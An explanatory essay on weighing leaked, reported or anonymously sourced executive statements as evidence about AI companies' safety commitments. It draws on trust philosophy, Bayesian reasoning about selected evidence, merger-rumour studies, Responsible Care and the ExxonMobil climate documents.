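# How much a company's leaked or reported executive statements should change trust in its safety commitments

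## What a safety commitment is and how a reported statement bears on it

A safety commitment is a public promise by a company that builds advanced AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta, about how it will limit the harm those systems could do. For example, a company may promise to test a model before releasing it, to protect its weights (the numerical parameters a thief would need to run a copy), or to hold a model back if it proves too dangerous. Most of these promises are voluntary and carry no legal penalty if broken, and the public can't see much of the work that would show whether a company is keeping them.

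Outsiders therefore look for other evidence. Some of the most widely discussed evidence is what executives have reportedly said in private, such as a leaked message to staff, an email disclosed in a lawsuit, or a remark that a former employee remembers. Such a statement can seem to reveal the company's real views. How much it should change anyone's confidence in the promise depends on what the company promised, how the statement became public, and how many other statements someone passed over to find it.

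### Trusting a company to keep its word

According to the philosopher Katherine Hawley, whose view is described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, trusting someone to do something means believing they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to meet it. Distrusting them means believing they have that commitment but not relying on them to meet it. If a colleague always brings too much lunch and you eat the leftovers, you rely on them to misjudge how much they need, but they haven't wronged you if one day nothing is left. If the two of you had planned to share lunch, you could reasonably feel betrayed.

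Neither trust nor distrust is appropriate where there is no commitment. Hawley's example is the desert outside a Wild West town, where everybody knows there are no rules. A traveller there may try to predict whether an armed stranger will shoot, but the stranger has made no promise either way. Similarly, if a company never promised to slow down, an executive's private message about going faster may be alarming and reveal a lot about the company's priorities, but it is not evidence that the company will break its word.

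*Commitment in cases of trust and distrust* (Tallant, 2017) argues that Hawley's definition of distrust is too broad. A shopper may be sure that an online retailer will deliver by Christmas, as it promises, but still buy from a local shop to support it. By Hawley's definition, this shopper distrusts the retailer, which seems wrong. Tallant instead defines distrust as not relying on someone because of reservations about their reliability. By the same reasoning, a government can send inspectors to every AI company without distrusting any of them.

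Kirby, Kirton and Crean (2018), in *Do corporations have a duty to be trustworthy?*, apply Hawley's account to companies and distinguish commitments from aspirations, aims and predictions. A commitment gives the company a reason to act that overrides later reasons against, including profit, and it entitles somebody else to demand an explanation if the company fails. "We will not release a model that fails this test" is therefore a commitment, while "We aim to lead the industry on safety" probably isn't. Many real promises fall somewhere between. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, studied eight commitments that the US government secured from AI companies in 2023 and found the wording often so vague that they had to devise their own criteria for what counted as meeting them.

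Game theorists use "commitment" more narrowly. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), an actor makes a commitment by binding itself so that going back on it is impossible or carries a penalty. Many AI safety commitments fit Hawley's sense but only weakly fit this one, because the company that wrote the policy can usually rewrite it.

Hawley had doubts about extending her own theory to companies, and *Trustworthy Groups and Organisations* argues that we can mostly think about groups in terms of reliability and keep trust and betrayal for the individuals inside them. Bennett (2023), in *Trusting groups*, accepts that Hawley's arguments shift the burden of proof but defends trust in groups on the basis of commitments. The disagreement matters for whether anyone should resent a company. It matters less for predicting whether the company will keep a promise, because reliability is enough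 for that. The prediction should also be about a particular promise, since someone can sensibly expect a company to publish its test results but doubt that it will ever cancel a profitable release.

### Three explanations of one remark

A company that has promised to hold back any model that fails a certain safety test may be steadfast, yielding or insincere. A steadfast company means the promise and can keep it. A yielding company means the promise when it makes it, but gives way when a rival releases something better or money runs short. An insincere company's leaders never meant the promise and made it to please regulators, recruits or the press.

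Kirby and colleagues describe several ways in which companies break commitments, and executives' messages may reveal only some of them. Ford's president and board knew that the fuel tank of the Pinto, a compact car, often ruptured in rear-end collisions, but they sold the car after calculating that the benefits outweighed the expected legal costs. Decisions made at that level can leave a written record. In the LIBOR scandal, several banks misreported the interest rates at which they borrowed from one another, although management had never decided that they should. Individual rate-setters colluded with traders in return for favours, and management had designed the system of checks badly. Searching the chief executive's messages would not necessarily have uncovered this. A company can also make conflicting promises, for instance to investors and to the public. Kirby and colleagues think this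 rarely excuses a breach, because making a commitment includes making sure that one can keep it alongside the others.

Suppose three executives write privately about their company's safety pledge. The first writes that it was good publicity and nobody needs to follow it, which sounds insincere. The second writes, "if they ship in March, I don't see how we wait." This executive may care about the pledge a great deal, but the message suggests that the company will give in to competitive pressure. The third complains that the testing team has two people and no budget, which bears on whether the company can keep its pledge but hardly on whether it is sincere. Reporters could describe all three messages as executives privately undermining a safety pledge.

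Who made the statement also matters. Hawley observes that when a spokesperson issues a statement, the group bears any responsibility for its truth. A private remark expresses one person's view, which the company has not adopted. It is therefore better evidence of what the company will do if it comes from a chief executive who can overrule the safety team than if it comes from someone with no say in releases.

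### How the words reach the public

In an on-record interview, the speaker knows the audience, chooses the words and can dispute what is published. Readers learn who spoke, but they get a version prepared for publication, and even a direct quotation may not match what the speaker said. A leaked text, if genuine, gives the executive's actual words to colleagues. But the leaker has chosen which text to release and how much of the thread to include, so the words may be accurate but lack the context needed to understand them.

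Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over internal documents. It produces large amounts of authentic text, which opposing lawyers search for the most damaging statements. The company's lawyers can at least show the court the rest of a quoted conversation.

When a source is unnamed, the reporter knows who is speaking but the reader does not, so the reader has little means of judging whether the source was in the room or has a grievance. Hearsay, in everyday use, is a second-hand report of what somebody else said. The legal term is narrower and covers a statement made outside the courtroom that one side offers to prove that what it asserts is true. Courts distrust hearsay, according to teaching material from Lewis & Clark Law School, because the original speaker took no oath, the jury could not watch them speak, and above all the opposing side cannot cross-examine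 them. Anonymous sourcing and hearsay often occur together. If a newspaper's unnamed source recalls what a colleague heard the chief executive say, the reader is relying on the memory and honesty of two people they cannot identify.

### Why the speaker might have said it

Economists call a statement cheap talk if making it doesn't directly help or hurt the speaker, whether or not it is true. Listeners can still learn from such statements. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) describes an applicant, Sally, and an employer, Rayco, which has one demanding job and one undemanding job. If Sally would enjoy the demanding job only if she is able, she has no reason to lie about her ability, and Rayco can believe her. If the demanding job pays so well that she wants it regardless, she would claim high ability either way, so Rayco learns nothing from the claim. If she is tempted to exaggerate only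 a little, Rayco can still learn roughly how able she is.

Companies want the public to believe their safety promises whether or not they intend to keep them, so a public promise alone may be weak evidence that a company will keep it. Private remarks can also be meant to influence their audience. An executive who tells engineers that a competitor is weeks ahead may believe it, or may want them to work through the weekend. According to Farrell and Rabin, people normally start from the literal meaning of what they hear and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?" That question applies to a leaked message to staff as much as to a press release.

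Unguarded words can still be revealing. Hawley notes that people give away truths without vouching for them, as when their questions show what preoccupies them or a strenuous denial of interest suggests that they are interested. An executive's offhand message may be revealing in the same way. The executive did not write it to persuade the public, which removes one source of distortion, although whoever passed it on may well have wanted to persuade.

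A costly signal carries more information because it would be too expensive for someone who did not mean it. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, writing in 2023 for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, define costly signals by the price the sender pays, political, reputational or monetary, for backing down. They describe four ways of creating that price:

- tying hands, by making a public commitment in front of an audience that will notice a retreat
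- sunk costs, which the sender pays from the start, such as large investments in testing facilities
- installment costs, which fall due later, such as continuing verification of AI systems
- reducible costs, which the sender pays up front but can recover over time, such as investment in models that are easier to interpret

Their examples of tying hands include public commitments to test AI models, so a company takes some risk if it breaks a published safety promise. The size of that risk depends on whether anyone would find out and care.

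Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 may be an example of a costly act. As the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts, Anthropic judged the model too capable at cyberattack for broad release and gave access only to selected technology partners. Holding back a product normally means giving up sales, but the announcement also advertised how powerful the model was, and the partners still got to use it, so the net cost is hard to judge from outside. The act's weight as evidence depends on how probable it is that an insincere company would have done the same.

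Statements against interest get extra weight for a related reason. US Federal Rule of Evidence 804(b)(3) (text reproduced by Indiana University) lets a court hear a statement so damaging to the speaker's own finances or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it was true. The Tenth Circuit (2015), a federal appeals court, explained that the speaker must be unavailable as a witness. In a criminal case, a statement that exposes the speaker to criminal liability also needs corroborating circumstances.

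A statement is against interest only if it went against the speaker's interests when it was made, so not every embarrassing leak qualifies. An executive writing to a trusted colleague usually doesn't expect the message to hurt them, because they don't expect it to be published. The message may well be candid, but that is because it was private. An executive who tells a reporter on the record that the company will probably miss its own safety deadline comes much closer to making a statement against interest.

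### Grading the source apart from the story

Many intelligence agencies use the Admiralty code to grade reports from people they cannot fully check. *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments of information* (Kelly, Budescu and colleagues, 2025) dates the code to the 1940s. An officer gives each report a letter from A to F for the reliability of the source and a number from 1 to 6 for the credibility of the information. E marks a source with a bad record, and F marks one whose reliability the officer cannot judge, typically because nobody has used it before. A 1 means that a separate source confirms the information, a 5 that it contradicts earlier reports or established behaviour, and a 6 that there is nothing to compare it with. Under the NATO wording that Dragos submitted to a research working group, the letter and the number "must be considered independently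 of each other".

That separation is useful with news about AI companies, where readers tend to let one judgement influence the other. A detail from a first-time unnamed source that a published document later confirms would be graded F1. A story from a normally dependable source that conflicts with everything else known about the company would be roughly B5. Neither grade determines what a remark implies about the promise. An authentic email can be A1 as proof of what an executive wrote and still be weak evidence of what the company will do.

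### Putting numbers on a damaging remark

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. In its odds form, it is:

**odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio**

The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability of its rival. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of the evidence if the rival is true.

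The odds before the evidence come from the prior, the probability one gave to the company keeping its promise before the remark appeared. For a rough starting point, Wang and colleagues split the White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public documentation, up to the end of 2024, that each of 16 companies met them. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Wang and colleagues used only what companies themselves disclosed, so a company that scored zero may have done good work without publishing it. A 53% score does not mean a 53% chance of keeping some future, more demanding promise, but it is a reason not to start with a prior near 0% or 100%.

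Suppose, as an invented example, that the prior probability that a company is trustworthy and will keep its promise is 60%. The odds that it is untrustworthy are then 40 to 60, or 0.67. Suppose also that 0.2% of internal messages at a trustworthy company contain a damaging remark, compared with 0.5% at an untrustworthy one. If one message drawn at random contains such a remark, the likelihood ratio is 0.5 divided by 0.2, or 2.5. The odds of untrustworthiness rise to 1.67, and trust falls from 60% to about 38%.

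Few leaks happen that way. More often, someone has searched many messages for the worst one. Suppose they searched 1,000. At a trustworthy company, the probability that none contains a damaging remark is 0.998^1000, or about 14%, so the search finds one 86% of the time. At an untrustworthy company, it finds one 99% of the time. Finding one therefore has a likelihood ratio of only 99/86, or about 1.15, and trust falls to about 57%.

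| Messages searched | Search succeeds at a trustworthy company | Search succeeds at an untrustworthy company | Likelihood ratio | Trust afterwards (from 60%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.5% | 2.5 | 38% |
| 100 | 18% | 39% | 2.2 | 41% |
| 1,000 | 86% | 99% | 1.15 | 57% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 1.0 | 60% |

The message could be word for word the same in every row.

### Reasoning from selected evidence

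Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007) illustrates the general principle with a coin that favours either heads or tails by two to one, with both cases equally likely at first. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. The probability that the coin favours heads could be almost anything, because it depends on how the speaker chose which flips to mention. If they settled on those three flips in advance, the probability is about 89%. If they report every head and never mention tails, the other seven flips were tails, and the probability is about 6%.

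So the evidence is always that a speaker with a certain way of choosing what to report said the fourth flip was heads. Similarly, the evidence from a leaked remark is that this leaker, with this access and these motives, released this message and not others.

The company example works like the coin example. In 1,000 messages, a trustworthy company would produce two damaging ones on average and an untrustworthy company five. If an honest searcher reported exactly five damaging messages among all 1,000, trust should fall to about 23%. If they reported exactly one, trust should rise to about 92%, since even a trustworthy company would usually have produced more. Leaks seldom come with such a count. Companies also differ greatly in how much of their internal communication outsiders have seen, so a longer list of embarrassing quotations may only mean that outsiders have seen more.

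Yudkowsky warns against using the selection of evidence as an all-purpose excuse, as in "That argument was filtered, therefore I can ignore it." Someone who already knows the case well has no reason to assume that a critic has left out many favourable facts, and must still account for the uncomfortable evidence. Selection is more likely to mislead a newcomer who has heard only one side. Yudkowsky also describes the theory behind most courts, that two opposing sides will between them bring out all the evidence. On that theory, an email that holds up when challenged at trial should count for more than the same email in an anonymous leak. The theory works less well when a question has more than two sides.

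The most serious omission in the 1,000-message example is that it treats all damaging remarks alike. Some remarks are so grave that even a long search would probably never find one at a trustworthy company. Suppose an order to falsify a safety test appears in one message per million at a trustworthy company and one per 10,000 at an untrustworthy one. A search of 1,000 messages would find such an order about 0.1% of the time at the first and 9.5% at the second. The likelihood ratio is about 95, barely below the 100 for a random draw, and trust falls from 60% to under 2%. A long search makes sarcasm, impatience and boasting much weaker evidence, because every large organisation has plenty of them, but it barely weakens the evidence from an instruction to deceive.

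Real messages are also not independent of one another. One bad week can prompt twenty angry emails, which give a reader much less information than twenty remarks spread over several years.

The example also has only two kinds of company, and dividing the untrustworthy kind into yielding and insincere companies can change what a reader should conclude. Suppose the priors are 60% for steadfast, 30% for yielding and 10% for insincere. A remark that is ten times as probable from an insincere company as from either of the others lowers the probability that the company is steadfast to about 32% and raises the probability that it is insincere to about 53%. A remark about competitive pressure that is three times as probable from a yielding company as from either of the others lowers the probability of steadfastness to about 38%, but it also lowers the probability of insincerity to about 6%. Confidence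 in the promise falls by a similar amount in both cases, but after the second remark the reader has less reason than before to think the executives are lying.

### When several reports are really one

Under Bayes' rule, a reader can multiply likelihood ratios only when the pieces of evidence are independent of each other, given the hypothesis. Three separate damaging remarks, each drawn at random with a ratio of 2.5, would have a combined ratio of about 15.6 and lower trust from 60% to 9%. Three articles about one remark that all rest on the same unnamed person count as one piece of evidence, and lower trust to about 38% at most. The extra articles add a little evidence if each newsroom questioned the source separately, and hardly any if the later ones quote the first.

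Suppose three people who attended a meeting, and have not compared notes, each recall the chief executive making the same remark. Their agreement makes it much more certain that the chief executive said it, but their accounts together can count for no more than one confirmed remark.

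## How accurate quotations, unnamed sources and executives' own words prove to be

Even when several witnesses agree on what a chief executive said, most people see the remark only as a short quotation in a news story. They have to decide whether to believe the report and whether the executive meant it. Hardly any research on either question concerns AI companies. The best comes from finance and the chemical industry, where outsiders could later check what companies and reporters had said.

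### Quotations

The words inside quotation marks may not be exactly what the speaker said. In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), a psychoanalyst sued over quotations in a magazine profile that did not appear word for word on the tapes of his interviews. The US Supreme Court ruled that deliberately changing a speaker's words does not count as knowing falsehood in a libel case unless the change materially alters the meaning. So a reporter may tidy up an executive's sentence, and a reader who bases an argument on one adverb in it is assuming more precision than the law requires.

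An accurate quotation can still mislead if its context is missing. Fallacy Files' *Quoting Out of Context* calls this a "contextomy" when the cut changes the meaning, and says that the shorter the passage, the more its meaning depends on context. In one example from the site's *Familiar Misquotations*, Ben Bradlee, the editor of the Washington Post, seems to say "To hell with the news" and that he now cares about causes instead. Bradlee did speak those words, but he was warning that people who talk that way end up with a "kooky constituency" to answer to. The cut version seems to come from a book published the year after the conference where he spoke.

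Matthew McGlone, a communication researcher, reported in 2005 that a misleadingly cut quotation could give people a false impression of the speaker's meaning, and that this impression still affected how they read the words after seeing them in context. If the same happens with leaked messages, a company that publishes the whole thread a week later will win back only some of the readers it lost. Readers who want to judge a remark fairly should look for the full text before forming a view, especially if the quotation is only a few words long.

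### Unnamed sources and merger rumours

Many reports about AI companies rely on unnamed sources, and outsiders can rarely find out whether those sources were right. Merger rumours are easier to check because outsiders can see whether a bid follows. *Rumor Has It* (Ahern and Sosyura, 2015) collected 501 merger rumours that newspapers published between 2000 and 2011 and traced each to the first article that reported it. It counted a rumour as accurate if the target company received a public bid within a year.

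By that definition, 167 of the rumours, or 33%, were accurate. Under stricter tests, newspapers named the right bidder in 15% of cases, and in 8.4% they named the right bidder for a bid that came within a month. Other studies have found that 70% to 90% of takeover rumours never lead to a bid.

In the sample, 92% of the articles relied on unnamed sources. The other 8% were not detectably more accurate, but there were only about 40 of them, so Ahern and Sosyura could easily have missed a real difference. On the day of the article, the target's shares rose about two percentage points more if the source was unnamed, even though those rumours were no more likely to come true.

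Other features of the article and its writers predicted accuracy better. The table shows the factor by which each feature multiplied the odds that a rumour came true, calculated from the study's regression coefficients. The p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least that large if the feature made no difference.

| Feature | Odds multiplied by | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Says the companies are already in talks (compared with speculation) | 3.7 | 0.001 |
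| Target confirms the rumour (compared with declining to comment) | 3.4 | 0.010 |
| A reporter on the story has a journalism degree | 3.2 | 0.003 |
| Mentions a takeover price | 1.9 | 0.002 |
| A reporter on the story specialises in the target's industry | 1.8 | 0.073 |
| Source is unnamed | 1.4 | 0.603 |
| Target owns one of the world's most valuable brands | 0.6 | 0.078 |
| One percentage point more hedging words, such as "maybe" or "appears" | 0.4 | 0.001 |
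| Target denies the rumour (compared with declining to comment) | 0.4 | 0.271 |

For example, if a purely speculative rumour had a 25% chance of coming true, an otherwise similar one that described talks in progress would have about a 55% chance. The figures come from three separate regressions, so multiplying them all together would overstate what a reader can learn.

A newspaper's age and circulation were unrelated to the accuracy of its rumours, and reporters who had won or been shortlisted for major prizes were not clearly more accurate than the rest. Individual reporters' accuracy varied a lot. Dennis Berman of the Wall Street Journal was right about 62.5% of the 24 rumours he broke, while his colleague Robert Frank was right about 23% of his 13. A company's denial was little guide to whether a rumour was true, but fewer than 4% of targets issued one, so that estimate is very imprecise.

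Probably the most relevant result is that newspapers published far more rumours about large companies with well-known brands, and that those rumours came true less often. Ahern and Sosyura think editors accept weaker stories when many people will want to read them. OpenAI and Meta are about as newsworthy as companies get, so editors are presumably tempted to do the same with stories about them.

Heavily tweeted merger rumours were no more likely than others to come true, though they moved share prices more, according to Boston College's summary of a 2020 study by Susan Shu and co-authors. The researchers concluded that people shared the stories because they were attention-grabbing.

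How much of this applies to reports about safety depends on the kind of report. A story that a company plans to delay a model or close its safety team is a lot like a merger rumour, because insiders with their own motives are describing a decision that the company may not have made yet and can still reverse. But a story about what an executive said at a meeting concerns the past, so it can be completely true even if nothing comes of what was said.

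The 33% is not the probability that an unnamed employee is telling the truth, because half of the merger articles were speculation and did not claim that any talks were taking place. Some of the others may have described real talks that later collapsed, which the study counts as inaccurate. Collapsed talks probably don't explain Ahern and Sosyura's result about famous companies, because they found that public bids for newsworthy companies were no more likely to be withdrawn than bids for other companies. But nobody knows how many of the 334 "inaccurate" rumours were based on real talks.

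It seems more reasonable to apply the predictors of accuracy here than the percentage itself. A story by a specialist reporter that cites dates and documents deserves more confidence than one full of "could" and "may", whichever newspaper prints it. A report that a company is *considering* breaking a promise should change a reader's trust much less than a report that it has broken it.

### What established outlets will and won't make up

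Scott Alexander's *Bounded Distrust* (2022) suggests another way to use sources one doesn't fully trust. Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, imagines a liberal who distrusts Fox News and sees it reporting, with live footage, that a gunman has shot twenty people in Yankee Stadium. He argues that the liberal should believe the report, because although Fox may be badly slanted, inventing a mass shooting and staging the footage would go far beyond anything it has done. Readers should therefore limit their distrust to the kinds of falsehood an outlet is willing to publish.

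If the same holds for AI companies, an established newspaper is very unlikely to invent a memo. It is much more likely to print the harshest sentence from a real memo, or to describe two employees' complaints as "growing alarm" inside the company. A reader could then accept that the memo exists without believing the headline.

Zvi Mowshowitz's reply, *On Bounded Distrust*, accepts the central idea and calls the ability to apply it a vital life skill. Applying it requires knowing an outlet's unwritten rules, its incentives, and the consequences it would face if caught in lies of various sizes. But Mowshowitz objects that the skill is difficult and often "anti-inductive", meaning that a pattern can stop working because people have learned to rely on it. For instance, if everyone trusts leaked documents completely, forging one becomes more worthwhile.

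Most people don't know a newspaper's unwritten rules and have to ask someone who does. That person may say "they wouldn't lie about this," but may be mistaken or share the newspaper's bias, so the listener has to decide whether to trust them too. Also, not everyone who works at a newspaper follows its rules. Jayson Blair, a New York Times reporter who resigned in 2003, invented quotations and scenes even though the newspaper had a rule against it.

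These objections weaken the principle but do not refute it. It works best where many people could expose a lie. If a newspaper fabricated a message to a company's entire staff, hundreds of people would know they had never received it. But if a single source describes a private conversation between two executives, hardly anyone can contradict the account, and the newspaper itself may be unable to tell if it is false.

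### Listening for deception in executives' words

Some readers think they can tell from the phrasing of an accurate and complete quotation whether the executive is being honest. Larcker and Zakolyukina (2012), in *Detecting Deceptive Discussions in Conference Calls*, tested whether a statistical model could do this, using 29,663 transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives present quarterly results and take questions. The transcripts covered September 2003 to May 2007 and provided 17,150 samples of speech by chief executives and 16,032 by chief financial officers.

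The researchers labelled a call deceptive if the company later had to make a serious correction to the accounts discussed on it. They used four definitions of a serious correction. The loosest labelled about 14% of the calls deceptive, and the strictest, which required the US financial regulator to have charged the company or its executives with fraud or material misstatement, labelled under 2%. They then tested whether a model could predict these labels from 19 measures of language, such as the number of words and how often the speaker used "I" or expressed anxiety.

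The method did only slightly better than chance. Given one deceptive call and one truthful call, it rated the deceptive one as more suspicious 57% to 67% of the time, depending on the executive's job and the definition of deception, compared with 50% for random guessing. It still roughly matched or beat most of the accounting-based methods it was compared with.

If an investor flagged the most suspicious 10% of chief executives' calls, they would catch about 25% of the calls that were deceptive by the strictest definition and wrongly flag about 10% of the others, a likelihood ratio of roughly 2.5. But deceptive calls were so rare that about 96 of every 100 flagged calls would be false alarms.

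A reader with one leaked quotation has less to judge from than the model, which typically used about 2,900 words from each chief executive. The individual cues are also unreliable. Deceptive executives used more phrases like "you know" and "everybody knows", and deceptive chief executives used more words like "fantastic" and fewer that expressed anxiety. When Larcker and Zakolyukina compared executives with their own earlier calls, the "you know" effect disappeared, while deceptive chief executives said "I" less than usual. Part of what looked like deception may therefore have been personal style.

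The labels are imperfect too, because Larcker and Zakolyukina could not be certain that the executives knew the accounts were wrong when they spoke. Their model counted words without considering context, and most of the companies were large and profitable. More importantly, earnings calls are public and often rehearsed, so the same cues may not appear in a private message about a safety test. An executive's tone, whether in an interview or in a leak, should change a reader's confidence very little. An executive's claims about what the company has done are usually better evidence, because someone may be able to check them.

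### Advertised values and employees' views

A company's own description of its values is even weaker evidence. Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2015), in *The value of corporate culture*, read the websites of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms, in 2011. They found that 85% of the companies had a section on their culture or principles, and 70% advertised integrity and respect. How often and how prominently a company mentioned such values had no significant correlation with its short-term or long-term performance. In an earlier draft, they reported that advertised values were also uncorrelated with the values that employees, and even managers, actually held.

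A company's claim to hold a value may be weak evidence that it does, because the claim is easy to make and so everybody makes it. In Farrell and Rabin's terms, the word "integrity" on a company's website is cheap talk.

Employees' opinions were more informative. The Great Place to Work Institute had asked staff at more than 1,000 US companies two questions about management's integrity. Guiso and colleagues found that companies with higher scores on these questions were more productive and profitable and attracted more job applicants. An increase of one standard deviation in perceived integrity was associated with an increase of 0.19 standard deviations in Tobin's Q, which compares a company's market value with the cost of its assets, and 0.09 standard deviations in profitability.

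Employees who are well paid might give their managers good marks for everything. To allow for this, the economists controlled for answers to unrelated statements, such as "This is a physically safe place to work," and the correlation remained. They don't claim to have shown that integrity causes success. The study also doesn't measure whether companies kept promises to outsiders, and a company could be honest with its staff but mislead the public, or the other way round.

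The study gives some reason to value employees' opinions of their leaders, provided enough employees are asked. A former employee who tells a reporter that the chief executive can't be trusted is giving one person's answer to the kind of question used in the survey. The reader doesn't know how other employees would have answered, or whether the reporter spoke to several who disagreed. An anonymous survey of the entire staff, published whatever the results, would be far better evidence than a handful of interviews.

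Publicly traded companies scored 0.21 standard deviations lower on integrity than similar private ones, though integrity did not seem to decline at venture-backed companies when they went public. The difference is modest, and ownership is weak evidence about any single company's integrity.

### Promises without penalties

Sincere executives may still fail to keep a promise if breaking it has no consequences. A well-studied example is Responsible Care, a programme that the Chemical Manufacturers Association started in 1989, after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the US public with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%.

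The association required all of its roughly 180 members to adopt the programme's ten principles and six codes of practice. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) reports that the codes specified what companies should do but not what they should achieve. One required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how much, and a company could in practice satisfy it by using less paper in its offices. Members graded their own progress every year, and nobody from outside had to check. The association, whose approach one board member described as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", could expel members that persistently fell short but had never done so.

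King and Lenox set out two rival predictions. The optimistic one was that companies would improve anyway, because other chief executives would shame the laggards, new norms would spread, and members would learn better methods from one another. The pessimistic one was that dirty companies would join to hide among cleaner ones, and that some members would adopt the programme on paper without doing the work. The programme could then act as a "smoke screen" that made it harder for outsiders to tell good companies from bad. Lenox (2004) adds in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that when one company fails to regulate itself, the whole industry often suffers, which gives each member less reason to make the effort.

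King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is difficult to sustain without explicit sanctions. Later research on individual plants found worse results. In several versions of the analysis, members' plants increased their air pollution, weighted by toxicity and relative to output, by 7% to 9% compared with non-members' plants. The average plant was cutting its own by about 6% a year at the time.

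The industry replied that critics were describing an old version of the programme. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* reports that by 2002 the industry had replaced the codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme that third parties would verify. Lenox agreed that the chemical industry as a whole was getting cleaner, but credited this mainly to public pressure and greater efficiency.

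Voluntary AI safety commitments share several of the old programme's weaknesses, including vague targets and heavy reliance on self-reporting. The comparison is inexact because regulators could measure chemical emissions from many similar plants over many years, while an AI company may face the decision to withhold a dangerous model only once or twice. But the chemical companies' record is a reason to start with fairly low confidence in any promise that nobody outside the company can check or enforce, even before an embarrassing message leaks.

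A voluntary scheme can have more force if an outsider can act on its findings. The US nuclear industry's own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, twice passed its assessment of a member to the government regulator. The regulator carried out its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown.

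## ExxonMobil's climate documents and the Climatic Research Unit emails

Outsiders who read a leaked message from an AI company can rarely compare it with the rest of the company's records. Two older disclosures about climate change are better for testing first impressions, because researchers and official inquiries later examined much more of the evidence. In 2015, journalists published internal documents from Exxon, the oil company that merged with Mobil in 1999 to form ExxonMobil. The documents suggested that the company had misled the public, and later research largely supported this. In 2009, someone took emails from the Climatic Research Unit (CRU), a group at the University of East Anglia in England, and put them online. Some of the emails seemed to show scientists faking results, but later inquiries cleared the scientists of dishonesty.

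### What Exxon's scientists told its managers

Inside Climate News, a non-profit news organisation, obtained many of the Exxon documents, and the Los Angeles Times and Columbia University's journalism school reported on the same subject at about the same time. Most of the documents date from the late 1970s and the 1980s. In 1978, the Exxon scientist James Black showed the company's management committee a graph of the warming to expect if carbon dioxide levels doubled by 2050. A 1982 briefing, which circulated widely among managers, gave a best estimate of 1.3 to 3.1 °C of warming for a doubling.

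The same briefing contains the sentence "There is currently no unambiguous scientific evidence that the earth is warming." Exxon's critics and defenders could accurately quote the estimate and this sentence, respectively. The two are compatible because the scientists expected carbon dioxide to warm the planet but did not think anyone was likely to detect the warming before 1995.

ExxonMobil replied that journalists had "deliberately cherry-picked" its statements. It posted some of the documents on its website and invited people to read all of them and make up their own minds.

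### Coding every document

Two Harvard researchers, Supran and Oreskes (2017), accepted the invitation in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*. They collected 187 documents, including the internal papers that had led to the allegations, the publications ExxonMobil had listed in its defence, and 36 "advertorials". The advertorials were paid advertisements in the style of opinion articles, which Mobil and later ExxonMobil ran in the New York Times.

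The two researchers classified each document by whether it acknowledged that climate change was real and caused by humans, doubted it, did both, or took no position. To avoid judging old documents by later knowledge, they treated doubt about whether the planet was warming as reasonable up to 1990, and doubt about whether humans were responsible as reasonable up to 1995. Those were the years when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body, first reached each conclusion. One researcher coded all the documents, and both independently coded a random sample of 36. They agreed on the overall position of 89% of the sample.

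| Kind of document | Number | Number taking a position | Acknowledged | Doubted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed papers | 72 | 47 | 83% | 2% |
| Internal documents | 32 | 20 | 80% | 5% or less |
| Other publications | 47 | 35 | 66% | 17% |
| Advertorials | 36 | 26 | 12% | 81% |

The percentages cover only documents that took a position. The remainder were mixed or expressed doubt that was reasonable at the time.

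The figure of 80% for internal documents depends heavily on the allowance for reasonable doubt. Without it, only 17% simply acknowledged human-caused climate change, while 61% were mixed and 22% expressed doubt. All but two of the internal documents are also older than the IPCC's 1990 report, while the advertorials ran from 1989 to 2004. A company can change its mind in that time, although becoming less sure as the evidence grew stronger would be odd. The comparison between peer-reviewed papers and advertorials is more convincing, because the two contradicted each other in the same years, during the late 1990s and early 2000s.

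Exxon's scientists had published a lot of their climate research, and Supran and Oreskes concluded that the company had contributed to climate science. They rejected the suggestion, made in some press reports, that Exxon had suppressed this research. They instead accused it of telling the general public something different. They estimated that a typical paper had tens to hundreds of readers, whereas the advertorials could reach millions.

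Coding every document in a set stops researchers from picking only the damaging ones, but it can't correct for how the set was chosen. Inside Climate News had published 28 of the 32 internal documents, and nobody outside the company knows what else is in its archives. It helps that ExxonMobil had offered 22 of the 32 in its own defence. Comparing papers with advertorials has less of this problem because it needs no leaked documents. Outsiders could compare an AI company's technical reports with its advertising and lobbying in the same way.

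### The company's objections

ExxonMobil first pointed to a few sentences in two advertorials that it thought undercut the study. Oreskes and Supran (2017) replied in *Yes, ExxonMobil misled the public* that both advertorials were already among the 187 documents.

Kimberly Neuendorf, a communication professor whom ExxonMobil had hired to review the study, made a more serious criticism. According to Legal Newsline's *Exxon-funded analysis criticizes study that claimed company misled public about climate change*, she argued that coders should not know what the researchers are trying to find out. In this study the researchers were the coders, and Oreskes had tweeted two years earlier that "of course" Exxon had misled the public. Neuendorf added that classifying documents can't show how they affected readers.

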